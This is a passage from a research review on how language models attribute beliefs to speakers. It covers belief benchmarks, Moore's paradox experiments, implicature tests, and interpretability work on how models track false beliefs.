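- Turning the answers into lettered options, with C for "Unknown", changed the rate by at most 6.3 points.
- Moving it to first or second place changed the rate by at most 4.1 points.

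In one response the model said that it couldn't determine the answer and would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. The result for random words doesn't fit a simple version of that idea, because the behaviour continued without the familiar words. A model given "True", "False" and "Cerulean" apparently works out what the odd option is for. A person taking the test might do the same by making an inference about whoever wrote the question.

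The models also had some grounds for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they knew the answers to a share k of these puzzles and guessed the rest, their accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/2, so 66% implies that they knew about 32% of the answers. When the option was available, they chose it for 85.1% of puzzles that had no answer and 34.5% of solvable ones.

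Like the format that caused trouble, KaBLE's offers two opposed answers and an option that avoids choosing between them. Models may also choose that option more often when the believer is "I" than when it is "James", if they have learned to be wary of telling users what is in their own minds. Suzgun and colleagues give an example in which a user believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and GPT-4o replies that whether the user believes this is undeterminable.

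Still, the Undeterminable option probably accounts for only a small part of the failure. In the responses that Nguyen and Salim sorted, the model called the belief subjective and therefore undeterminable just 2.1% of the time, about a twentieth as often as it checked the facts. For "Do I really believe that p?", the 2024 version of KaBLE counted both Yes and Undeterminable as correct. Average accuracy on false beliefs was still only 44.7%, lower than for the plain question, so most of the answers were presumably No, which caution about the user's inner convictions can't explain. Running KaBLE without the third option would show how much the option contributes, but both teams kept it in every prompt.

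### Two-way choices and lists

The form of the answer also matters when a model has to track several people. FANToM, a test from 2023, uses small talk in which people come and go, so some miss what others say. Some questions ask what a particular person believes and offer two candidate answers. Others ask for a list of everyone who could answer a given question, or everyone who has heard a given fact. All of them depend on who was present when. Under a strict overall score, the model passes a conversation only if it answers every such question about it correctly.

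In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3% on the strict measure. A 2026 rerun used 174 of the original 870 sets of questions and graded answers with a language model instead of automatic scoring rules. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. Graduate students scored 87.5% in the original study.

The models did much better on the two-way choices than on the lists, while people scored about the same on both. The form of the question should matter little to a model that consistently tracks who knew what, but some of the difference comes from how the answers are scored. Guessing gets a two-way choice right half the time, while a list is right only if every name on it is right. A model that judges each person correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get a list of four people right only 81% of the time. People's scores would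 also drop on the lists if they made as many mistakes, so their similar scores on both suggest that they seldom lost track of anyone.

The individual errors have more than one cause. In one conversation, Opus 4.8 said a man knew a story that another speaker had told before the man arrived, which is a failure to track what he heard. In another, GPT-5.5 left a participant off a list because he had never explicitly said he understood the point, although he had been there throughout. GPT-5.5 may have followed the conversation but required too much evidence before naming someone. A two-way choice hides this kind of caution, because the model has to pick one of the two beliefs offered.

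The answer key isn't always right either. In one conversation, Elena hears a man describe a family tradition and then leaves. Nina arrives later, and he greets her as Elena. According to the key, he believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

### A first-person gap that came from prompt length

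A comparison that seems to vary only the person can also vary something else. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied whether models can notice interference with their own processing. They told a model that they might inject a "thought" into it, then added a pattern associated with a word such as "bread" to its internal activations. When they asked whether it detected an injected thought, Qwen3-235B answered yes up to 54% of the time, depending on the network layer where they added the pattern. It never answered yes when they added nothing.

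In the third-person version, the model read a transcript in which a researcher asked another model this question, and had to judge whether that other model had received an injection. The researchers still injected the pattern into the model that read the transcript. This model had no evidence about the other one, so a yes could only come from bias. At many layers, it said yes about as often as in the first-person version. At some early layers it said yes much less often, and an earlier version of the paper treated this difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states.

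But the third-person prompt was also much longer. Lederman and Mahowald wrote first-person prompts of similar length, in which the transcript showed a conversation between the researcher and "yourself". Reports of detection at the early layers fell to about the third-person level, even though the question was now about the model itself. They concluded that length had caused the gap and withdrew their earlier interpretation. The long first-person prompts also replaced a live question with a transcript, so the change in format may have contributed.

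Length can't explain the gap in KaBLE, where the "I" and "James" prompts differ by a couple of words. Length is a bigger concern in comparisons that rewrite a whole prompt in another grammatical person, as Yuan and colleagues did with their narrators.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried the opposite fix, using a short third-person prompt. They addressed the model as Qwen and asked whether it detected a thought injected into a second model called Chat. Qwen answered yes far more often than with the long transcript, but in many cases still less often than when asked about itself. Some of the first-person advantage may therefore be real. The researchers are wary of relying on it, because the results changed so much with the prompt and because Chat had a conversational role that Qwen doesn't normally encounter.

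## Whether models derive what an utterance means from the person who says it

A model can be right about a speaker either by inferring what a person in that position would say or by applying a learned rule about sentences of that kind. Rewording the prompt doesn't always distinguish the two, because a sufficiently general rule covers every rewording. A better test uses a sentence that may or may not make sense, depending on what the speaker is doing with it.

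### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The best-known version is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, since it often rains without people knowing. A speaker can also sensibly say the same about someone else, as in "It is raining, but James doesn't believe that it is." The oddity arises only with the speaker's own present belief, so a competent reader should find the first two sentences odd but not the one about James.

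The usual explanation for why "It is raining, but I don't believe that" sounds absurd is that people who assert that it is raining present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. There is no conflict if the speaker isn't asserting the first half. Suppose a teacher asks pupils to read out the line on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Her remark is sensible because she is reading out a line and then giving her opinion of it.

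In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. They used 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, plus Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without its reasoning mode. For 200 simple claims, the models read that Robin had sincerely said the claim followed by "but I don't believe that" (the Moorean sentence), "but that's okay" or "but it isn't", and then answered whether what she said made sense.

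Nearly all the models ranked the Moorean sentence between the ordinary sentence and the contradiction, as people do. They differed more on whether it made sense at all. In reasoning mode, Qwen and Haiku rejected it, while K2 and Gemma still accepted it about half the time.

Changing the second half to "but I don't believe that is the case", or putting other material between the halves, didn't raise any model family's overall acceptance of the sentence, though it did for a few individual models. The models therefore can't be relying on a memorised string of words, but they could still be applying a memorised rule, because every version states a claim and then denies believing it.

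The worksheet test keeps Robin's words the same but varies whether she is reading them aloud or making a comment of her own. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models accepted a sentence when she was reading aloud than when she was commenting.

| Robin's words | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
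| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is a control. Robin is in the same classroom, but her worksheet doesn't say "It's my turn", so she is asserting the sentence and it should still sound absurd. The models mostly treated it as absurd, so the classroom setting alone doesn't explain the 53 points.

This favours the speaker account, since the words stayed the same and the act changed. But the reading-aloud version also contains a surface cue, because the first half of Robin's sentence repeats text that the prompt has already put in quotation marks. The models may also have learned the exception along with the rule from texts about Moore's paradox. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning in these tests.

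### A formal model of speakers and listeners

Zheng and colleagues needed a precise description of reasoning about Robin to test whether the judgements came from it. They used the Rational Speech Act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model as three layers of inference, where s is a possible state of the world and u is an utterance.

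The literal listener rules out every state in which the utterance is false and keeps the rest in proportion to their prior probability P(s):

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Here ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right state, minus any cost C(u) of saying them:

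S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

The number α sets how strictly the speaker picks the best option. When α is 1 and utterances cost nothing, the speaker simply chooses each one in proportion to L₀(s | u). Finally, the pragmatic listener asks which states would have led such a speaker to say u:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Suppose there are three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker may use only one word to identify one of them. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. A speaker who means the blue circle would say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third, because "circle" identifies the object with certainty. A speaker who means the blue square would say "blue" half the time and "square" the other half. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" weighs 1/2 against 1/3 and gives the blue square a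 probability of 0.6, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

Zheng and colleagues applied this to four situations Robin might be in. In each, she can say that the gate is closed, that it isn't, or that she doesn't know, or she can say the Moorean sentence.

| Robin is | The gate is | Her evidence suggests | She believes | Moorean sentence literally true? | Allowed if she needs evidence? | Allowed if she needs belief? |
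|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | closed | closed | closed | no | no | no |
| Uninformed | closed | nothing | neither | yes | no | no |
| Doubting | closed | closed | not closed | yes | yes | no |
| Reading aloud | not closed | not closed | not closed | no | yes | yes |

The doubting Robin looked at the gate a minute ago and it was closed. But it has never been closed at this time of day before, and she keeps feeling that it isn't closed now.

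The basic model gives the wrong results. "The gate is closed" is true in three situations, while "I don't know" and the Moorean sentence are each true in two, so a literal listener assigns each compatible situation a probability of 1/3 after hearing the first and 1/2 after hearing either of the others. A speaker who cares only about truth and informativeness would therefore say the Moorean sentence 37.5% of the time when uninformed, which is the case Moore found absurd. The same speaker would never say it when reading aloud, because the gate isn't closed and the sentence is literally false.

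The researchers' solution was to replace truth with permission. Let A(s, u) be 1 if the norms of what Robin is doing allow her to say u in situation s, and 0 otherwise, and let N(u) be the number of situations in which u is literally true. Then

S₁(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

When she reads aloud, she only has to say what is printed. The weights are then 1/3 for "The gate is closed" and 1/2 for the Moorean sentence, or 40% and 60% after rescaling.

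Philosophers disagree about which norm governs assertion. Under the justification norm, people should assert only what their evidence supports, while under the belief norm they should assert only what they believe. Both norms forbid the uninformed Robin from asserting that the gate is closed. Only the justification norm allows the doubting Robin to assert it, because she has good evidence that the gate is closed but doesn't believe it. A listener who hears the Moorean sentence should therefore conclude that Robin is either doubting or reading aloud if speakers follow the justification norm, and that she is reading aloud if they follow the belief norm.

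### Comparing a model's listener with its own speaker

This provides a consistency test that doesn't depend on which norm is right. If a model judges sentences by reasoning about speakers, the situations it infers from the Moorean sentence should be the ones in which it predicts Robin would say that sentence.

Zheng and colleagues first asked the models why Robin might say each of the four sentences. They sorted about 10,500 answers per sentence into groups and settled on 12 situations, including one where she is teasing a worried friend and one where she is exhausted and says the wrong thing. Each model then answered two kinds of question about 50 of the claims. As the speaker, it read a situation and rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence. As the listener, it read a sentence and rated how likely each situation was. The researchers converted these ratings into probabilities, used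 two easy cases to set a cut-off, and counted any option below it as ruled out by the model.

The models' speakers did more than check whether a sentence was true, since none of them had the uninformed Robin say that the gate was closed or the Moorean sentence. The Qwen, Gemma and Haiku speakers mostly followed the belief norm. They predicted that the doubting Robin would say that the gate was not closed, against her own evidence. In reasoning mode, the K2 speakers fitted both norms equally well.

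The listeners sometimes considered situations possible in which the speaker would never say the sentence. The false-positive rate is the share of such situations that the listener considers possible. If the speaker rules out eight situations and the listener allows four of them, the rate is 0.5. Unusual prior beliefs can't justify a false positive, because the third equation multiplies the prior by zero. Without reasoning, the rate ranged from 0.02 to 0.34 across the four model families. With reasoning, it rose in every family, to between 0.27 and 0.58. Only three models without reasoning and one with it matched their own speakers in all 12 situations.

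Most false positives came from situations in which Robin disbelieves something true. As speakers, the models predicted that she would say what she believed, but as listeners they judged that she might well say the Moorean sentence, as if she followed her evidence.

The cut-off exaggerates this mismatch. As the speaker, Haiku gave a 7% chance that the doubting Robin would say the Moorean sentence, which counted as never. But it gave that sentence a low chance in every situation, with a maximum of 18%. Putting its speaker figures into the third equation, with all 12 situations equally likely beforehand, gives the doubting Robin a probability of about 9%. As the listener, Haiku gave her 15%. That discrepancy is real, but much smaller than one between impossible and likely. Across the 12 situations, Haiku's speaker and listener figures for the sentence correlate at about 0.7, so its two roles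 are loosely related.

### What the models wrote while reasoning

Zheng and colleagues also used another model to classify the steps in 1,741 pieces of written reasoning about the Moorean sentence. When the sentence came without context, 70% of the pieces named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and then answered No. When the context described Robin as doubting or reading aloud, the models mostly accepted the sentence after reinterpreting it, for example as an expression of inner conflict. The researchers found no case in which a model reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she was entitled to assert. They conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers."

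Haiku relied on the rule most rigidly. It cited the rule every time it read about the doubting Robin, and about half the time it rejected her sentence because of it. Yet as a listener, it had rated this situation among the most likely to produce the sentence.

The reinterpretations are harder to describe as recalled rules. In one example, Gemma 12B wrote that Robin's notes differed from what she had observed, and it took the first half of her sentence as a report of the notes and the second half as her own opinion. This reasoning uses what Robin saw and what she was doing, though it isn't the calculation in the Rational Speech Act model. A person who explained the sentence that way would seem to be thinking about the speaker. But as the researchers acknowledge, written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

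They list other limits too. The sentences were English templates covering only one form of the paradox, and larger commercial models may behave differently. The ratings also measure a model's expectations only indirectly, since the model may be bad at putting numbers on them.

### Whether people would pass the same test

Only the models took the consistency test in this experiment, so there are no human results to compare theirs with. Scontras and colleagues say that the predictions of Rational Speech Act models consistently match people's behaviour. But a theory can predict how people interpret utterances even if some people interpret them in ways that don't match how they themselves speak.

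There is some reason to expect people to perform differently as speakers and as listeners. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) reviews research in which language comprehension and production draw on shared knowledge but make different demands. One study of more than 100,000 young children found that comprehension usually developed earlier and further than production. Adults can also recognise a good reply that they wouldn't have thought of. Asked "How old is the current king of France?", a person has to notice the false assumption, decide to challenge it and find the words, while someone judging the answer "There is no king of France" can skip most of these steps. However, this research compares how well people do in the two roles and doesn't show that they would apply different norms in each.

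Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models on both producing and judging language, using the same material. In the first task, the models either replied to German prompts containing false assumptions or judged whether a given reply had challenged the assumption. In the second, they chose between words such as "the" and "a", or judged someone else's choice. Saying "a sun" sounds odd, for example, because the speaker could have said "the sun". In the third, they completed the conclusion of a logic puzzle or judged whether a conclusion followed.

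Many models, especially smaller ones, were better at judging responses than at producing them. Mistral-7B challenged false assumptions in 2% of its replies to one set of prompts but judged over 30% of replies correctly. Some stronger models were better at producing responses. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word themselves but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging word choice.

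Being right in one role also didn't reliably predict being right in the other. On one set of false assumptions, GPT-4o replied well to 97% of the items it judged correctly and only 3% of those it misjudged. But on word choice, it picked the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and all of those it misjudged. Some of the unevenness arose because models didn't follow the required answer format. For example, only 5% of Sonnet 4.5's judgements on the logic puzzles were usable.

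GPT-4.1 was 28 points better at completing conclusions in the logic puzzles than at judging them, although nothing in these puzzles depends on what a speaker believes. So a mismatch between speaker and listener roles, as in the Moore result, can't by itself show that a model fails to reason about speakers. It does count against the stronger claim that models use one coherent account of the speaker in both roles.

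### Implied meanings and the speaker who takes them back

Moore's paradox is well known, so the answer may be in a model's training data. The model has fewer rules to recall for everyday implied meanings, which linguists call implicatures. Suppose Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." She implies that Bo could buy them. If she adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now", she withdraws the suggestion, though she never stated it.

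Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 such cases. A model counted as recognising an implied meaning if it rated the implied statement more likely true than false, and as recognising the cancellation if the probability it gave that statement fell after the second remark. The table compares people with the best model on each measure. "Both" is the best score for getting the two steps right on the same item.

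| Material | Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", implying "not all" | Recognition | 100% | 100% |
| Conversations written for tests | Recognition | 91% | 81% |
| | Both | 90% | 76% |
| Real telephone conversations | Recognition | 78% | 60% |
| | Both | 72% | 40% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers counted people as recognising a meaning when their average rating was above their own usual level, while a model had to favour True over False. Still, the gap grows with natural conversation, where a listener has to work out why the speaker made a particular remark at that point.

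The perfect score on "some" is the least informative result in the table. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed both the context and the speaker's words, leaving only statements such as "Not all places nail them for tax", Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still accepted every one. Most "not all" statements are true, so a model can accept them without considering what a speaker meant.

Other controls show how models respond when the speaker does matter. Replacing the subtle cancellation with an explicit denial improved recognition, but outside the "some" items it generally still fell short of 100%. GPT-5.4's judgment stayed the same 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but changed correctly only 32% of the time after a remark that should have strengthened it. The 32% probably understates GPT-5.4's performance, because the researchers estimated its probabilities from ten samples.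 If it had already answered True all ten times, no remark could have raised the estimated probability.

### Reading "some" and "or" after longer reasoning

A listener usually takes "Some boys play" to mean that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that they all played would have said "all". This is the same inference as with the coloured shapes, applied to an ordinary word. But the sentence is still logically true when every boy plays, so it can be read either way.

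Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how longer reasoning changes the way models interpret "some" and "or". For example, they asked models whether they would conclude from "Some boys play" that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning made models more likely to read "some" or "or" literally, which leaves open "all" or "both". On the larger set of 300 items per word, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rates of "not all" and "not both" answers by about 38 points each. GPT-5's rate fell by about 20 points when it reasoned at high effort instead of minimal effort. Reasoning also made Qwen3-8B better at interpreting indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", so it didn't make the model more literal in every case.

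Kou and colleagues then cut a model's written reasoning short at successive points and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading in 36% of cases with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after its full reasoning. In about two thirds of its attempts, it would have given that reading if stopped early but rejected it by the end. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the later fall but not the initial rise.

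"Yes" was the answer that accepted the implied meaning, so a model that only became more or less willing to say "Yes" could appear to have changed its interpretation. The researchers checked for this in three ways. They removed the speaker's sentence and counted how often the model still said "Yes". They reversed the question, asking whether the matter was still open, so that "No" became the "not all" answer. They also offered three full statements about whether the second sentence followed from the first. The table shows the change in percentage points from the least reasoning to the most, averaged over "some", "or" and words such as "can".

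| Model | Implied reading, original question | Implied reading, flipped question | Implied reading, three statements | "Yes" with the sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −8.8 | +26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2 | −13.0 | −9.7 | +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8 | +5.0 | −1.3 | +3.9 |

Sonnet 4.6 appears to read more into the speaker's words on the original question, but the effect reverses when the question is flipped. Much of its apparent gain came from a growing tendency to answer Yes. GPT-5 also became more likely to answer Yes, which should have raised its score on the original question, so a Yes bias doesn't explain why that score fell. But GPT-5's change on the flipped question was too small to be reliable.

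The results for Qwen3-8B call for the same caution. When the question was flipped, reasoning raised the model's implied readings by about 23 points, which is what would happen if reasoning just made it more likely to say No. Implied readings still fell a lot in the three-statement version, but that version asked what must be true if the first sentence is true, which invites a literal answer. The evidence is clearer for Qwen3.5-9B, because reasoning made its answers more literal with the original question, the flipped question and the three statements.

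Kou and colleagues also repeated the cancellation test on Qwen3-8B. Reasoning lowered its recognition of "not all" from 100% to 65% and raised its recognition of cancellations from 46% to 94%. Both changes could have occurred simply because the model became less likely to accept "not all". Similarly, o3-mini improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones.

The shift toward literal readings might still come from thinking about a person, if the model infers that the question's writer wants strict logic. One exploratory result fits the idea that models can consider the speaker but often don't. When the researchers began Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intended to convey, it read "some" as "not all" in 45% of cases, against 1% when it reasoned normally. With a sentence of the same length recommending careful reasoning, the rate was 12%. But the sentence about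 the speaker is itself a cue, and in Qwen3-8B it recovered less than half of the lost "not all" readings.

The most direct test varied what the speaker knew. A listener who hears "Some of them are damaged" can infer that others are fine if the speaker has opened every box, but not if the speaker has opened only a few. A panel of at least five annotators with doctoral-level training discussed 24 scenarios of this kind. They judged "some" misleading in every case where the speaker had checked everything and fine in every case where the speaker hadn't. Most models made little use of this difference. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4 points between the two kinds of speaker. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the exception, with a difference of 84 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort, so it evidently used what the speaker had seen, though less when it reasoned for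 longer.

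## What the network computes when it tracks a belief

gpt-oss-120b's answers about "some" can't show how the model kept track of what the speaker had seen. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), researchers can search the model for a representation of who believes what and test whether that representation causes the answer.

### Signals a model contains and signals it uses

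A language model processes its prompt through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next word. Information moves between tokens only through attention, which each layer divides among many attention heads. A head picks out certain earlier tokens and copies some of their information forward. If a story opens with Alice seeing a truck and ends with a question about where she would look for it, some heads have to bring the location to the end of the prompt.

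The simplest way to look for a belief in these numbers is to train a probe. Researchers run the model on many stories, record its activations x, and fit a small classifier such as

p = σ(w · x + b),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that, for instance, the character believes a given statement. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use it, since a signal can be a by-product that no later layer reads.

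Researchers have to change a signal inside the model to find out whether it affects the answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations, as Cheng and colleagues did with assumptions about the user.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both probing and steering. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either while she watches or without her seeing. They trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B to detect whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads detected whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but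 those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

They then steered the model along the directions they had found with the probes. The table shows the percentage of belief questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Steered towards | Character missed the change | Character saw the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | nothing | 33 | 95 | 31 |
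| | "the character believes it" | 30 | 96 | 29 |
| | "the character believes it and it is false" | 66 | 85 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | nothing | 47 | 73 | 37 |
| | "the character believes it" | 50 | 73 | 42 |
| | "the character believes it and it is false" | 74 | 63 | 38 |

The direction for the character's belief was readable, but steering along it barely changed the answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts overwhelmed it. Steering along the combined direction had a large effect, and in Mistral it nearly doubled the share of stories for which the model got both versions right. In DeepSeek that share hardly moved, because the gain on false beliefs came with a loss on true ones. Steering would also produce this pattern if it only made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken.

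### How a model looks up what a character believes

A probe can find a belief without showing how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other is doing. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the researchers, the model proceeds like this:

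1. It labels each character, object and drink by whether it came first or second in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the character and object that go with that drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it carries their labels to the end of the prompt and looks for the drink stored with the same labels. This yields a pointer to the second drink.
4. It follows the pointer and fetches the word "coffee".

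The strongest evidence for the pointer is a patch that produced an answer that was correct for neither story. The researchers wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied this story's activations at the prompt's last token into the original. Copying them from after layer 56 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story, so those layers apparently held a pointer to the first drink and hadn't yet fetched the word. The effect was consistent across 80 cases.

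Some stories also said whether Carla could observe Bob's actions. When the researchers patched in the activations for a sentence saying that she could, together with the activations for the question, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to what she would have seen. This step most closely resembles the reasoning in a false-belief task, though the story states who can observe whom. The researchers could only partly establish what information the model retrieves at this step.

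A model that works this way isn't completing "Carla believes" with whatever usually follows such phrases. But the first three steps aren't specific to reasoning about minds. Earlier research that Prakash and colleagues built on had found similar labels in models that only had to match things with their properties.

### Keeping a belief apart from the facts

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examined what happens when belief and fact conflict. Bob and Carla's story doesn't test this, because nobody in it holds a false belief about a drink. In the study, models read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in either order, and completed "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers looked for a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations, that controlled the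 answer. This means that swapping only that part of the activations between two runs also swaps the answers.

One such subspace is at the colour word. After being trained on questions about Anna's belief, it controlled answers to questions about the fact almost as well, with 87% to 95% of its original effect in three models. So the models seem to store a believed colour and a real colour in the same way.

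Yet a probe at the same word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The subspace that controlled the answer didn't use that information to select between the two. Someone with only the probe result might have concluded that the model separates belief from fact at the colour word.

At the end of the question, the model chose between the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believed it was. Steele and colleagues took a component of the activations from an unrelated text, in which someone believed something about a different object in a different colour, and inserted it at the question's final token. The model switched from the real colour to the one Anna believed every time. It would have given the colour from the unrelated text if the component had carried a colour. A second component switched the answer from the believed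 colour to the real one, and neither component had much of the other's effect. They call these components routers.

The models also use these routers in ordinary runs. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced the model's accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size changed almost nothing.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it was not responding to a single verb, though it could still be responding to a learned family of belief phrases. In another set of stories, Anna painted a cup blue, Ben painted it red, and Carol saw only one of them do it, so the models had to infer her belief. Changing whom Carol saw changed the models' answers about her belief at least 98% of the time. The subspace for stated beliefs also controlled these inferred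 ones, and vice versa, although the overlap was weaker in one direction in a Qwen model trained as an assistant. KaBLE uses stated beliefs and false-belief stories require inferred ones, so this overlap gives some reason to think that findings about one apply to the other.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

If someone moves a truck while Alice is away, her belief about where it is becomes outdated. So does a photograph of the truck in its old place, but understanding what a photograph shows doesn't require a theory of mind. Psychologists have therefore long compared false beliefs with outdated photographs. In brain-imaging studies, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have mechanisms specifically for reasoning about minds, although others dispute it.

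Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, made a similar comparison in language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They used three kinds of prompt:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives out of sight. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where does the photograph show it?
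- A Python program copies a list and then changes one item in the original. What is that item in the copy?

The right answer in each case is the old value. In the matching versions, the new value is right because Alice watched the move, the photographer took the picture afterwards, or the program gave the original list a second name instead of copying it. Two other story templates involved dyed hair and a library book.

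The researchers wanted to separate two jobs: detecting that a belief, photograph or copy diverges from the current facts, and retrieving the answer. They therefore made some pairs of prompts that differed in divergence but had the same right answer, some that differed in the answer but not in divergence, and some that differed in both. For each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads, they copied the head's output at the final token from one prompt into the other and calculated

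s = m(after the patch) − m(before the patch).

Here m is the log-odds of the answer the patch should produce over the right answer to the unpatched prompt. Suppose Alice's belief is outdated in the first prompt and up to date in the second, but Elm Avenue is the right answer to both. Patching a head's output from the first prompt into the second will change nothing if the head carries only the street name, but should push the answer towards the truck's previous location if it carries "outdated".

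The heads that signalled divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, scores for the two roles correlated at only 0.21. When a pair of prompts differed in both respects, the sum of a head's two scores correlated at 0.98 with its effect. Gemma-2-27B showed the same split. The models appear to use largely different heads to detect that a belief is outdated and then to retrieve the location.

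The divergence heads were also much the same for all three kinds of prompt. Their scores correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code.

Similar scores might still come from different signals, so the researchers tried transferring the signal from one kind of prompt to another. They selected 22 heads that detected divergence in the belief stories and computed the difference between the heads' average outputs on outdated and up-to-date prompts. Adding this difference, called a direction, to the heads' outputs should push the model towards the other answer. On belief prompts, the direction from other belief prompts shifted the log-odds by 20.9 more than a random push of the same size. The direction from photographs shifted them by 23.2, and the one from Python code by 15.6. The next table gives each effect as a percentage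 of the effect of a direction from the same kind of prompt as the one being tested.

| Prompts steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Reversing the directions reversed the effect on belief prompts, and shuffling them among the heads nearly eliminated it. A signal from prompts about photographs, which involve no mind, shifted answers about Alice as strongly as one from prompts about beliefs. Transfer to the other two kinds of prompt was weaker, so the signals overlap but are not identical.

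In the stories, the outdated location always came first, so the "divergence" heads might have been signalling "the first place mentioned". Sahin and colleagues tested this with Python programs, in which they could vary position separately. The heads' outputs grouped the programs by whether each program copied the list (a correlation of 0.85) and only weakly by the item's position (at most 0.21). When the answer was in the same position in both programs, patching still had roughly 90% or more of its usual effect. Position is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the test didn't use stories.

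In false-belief stories, the later heads attended over three times as much to the old location as to the new one. Removing the divergence signal made them attend more to the new location, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as after a random change. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% after a random change. The signal influences the answer, but Qwen must also have other ways of reaching it.

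### The general-machinery account

According to the general-machinery account, Qwen answers the question about Alice much as it answers the one about the copied list, by detecting that a stored version no longer matches the current one and retrieving the stored value.

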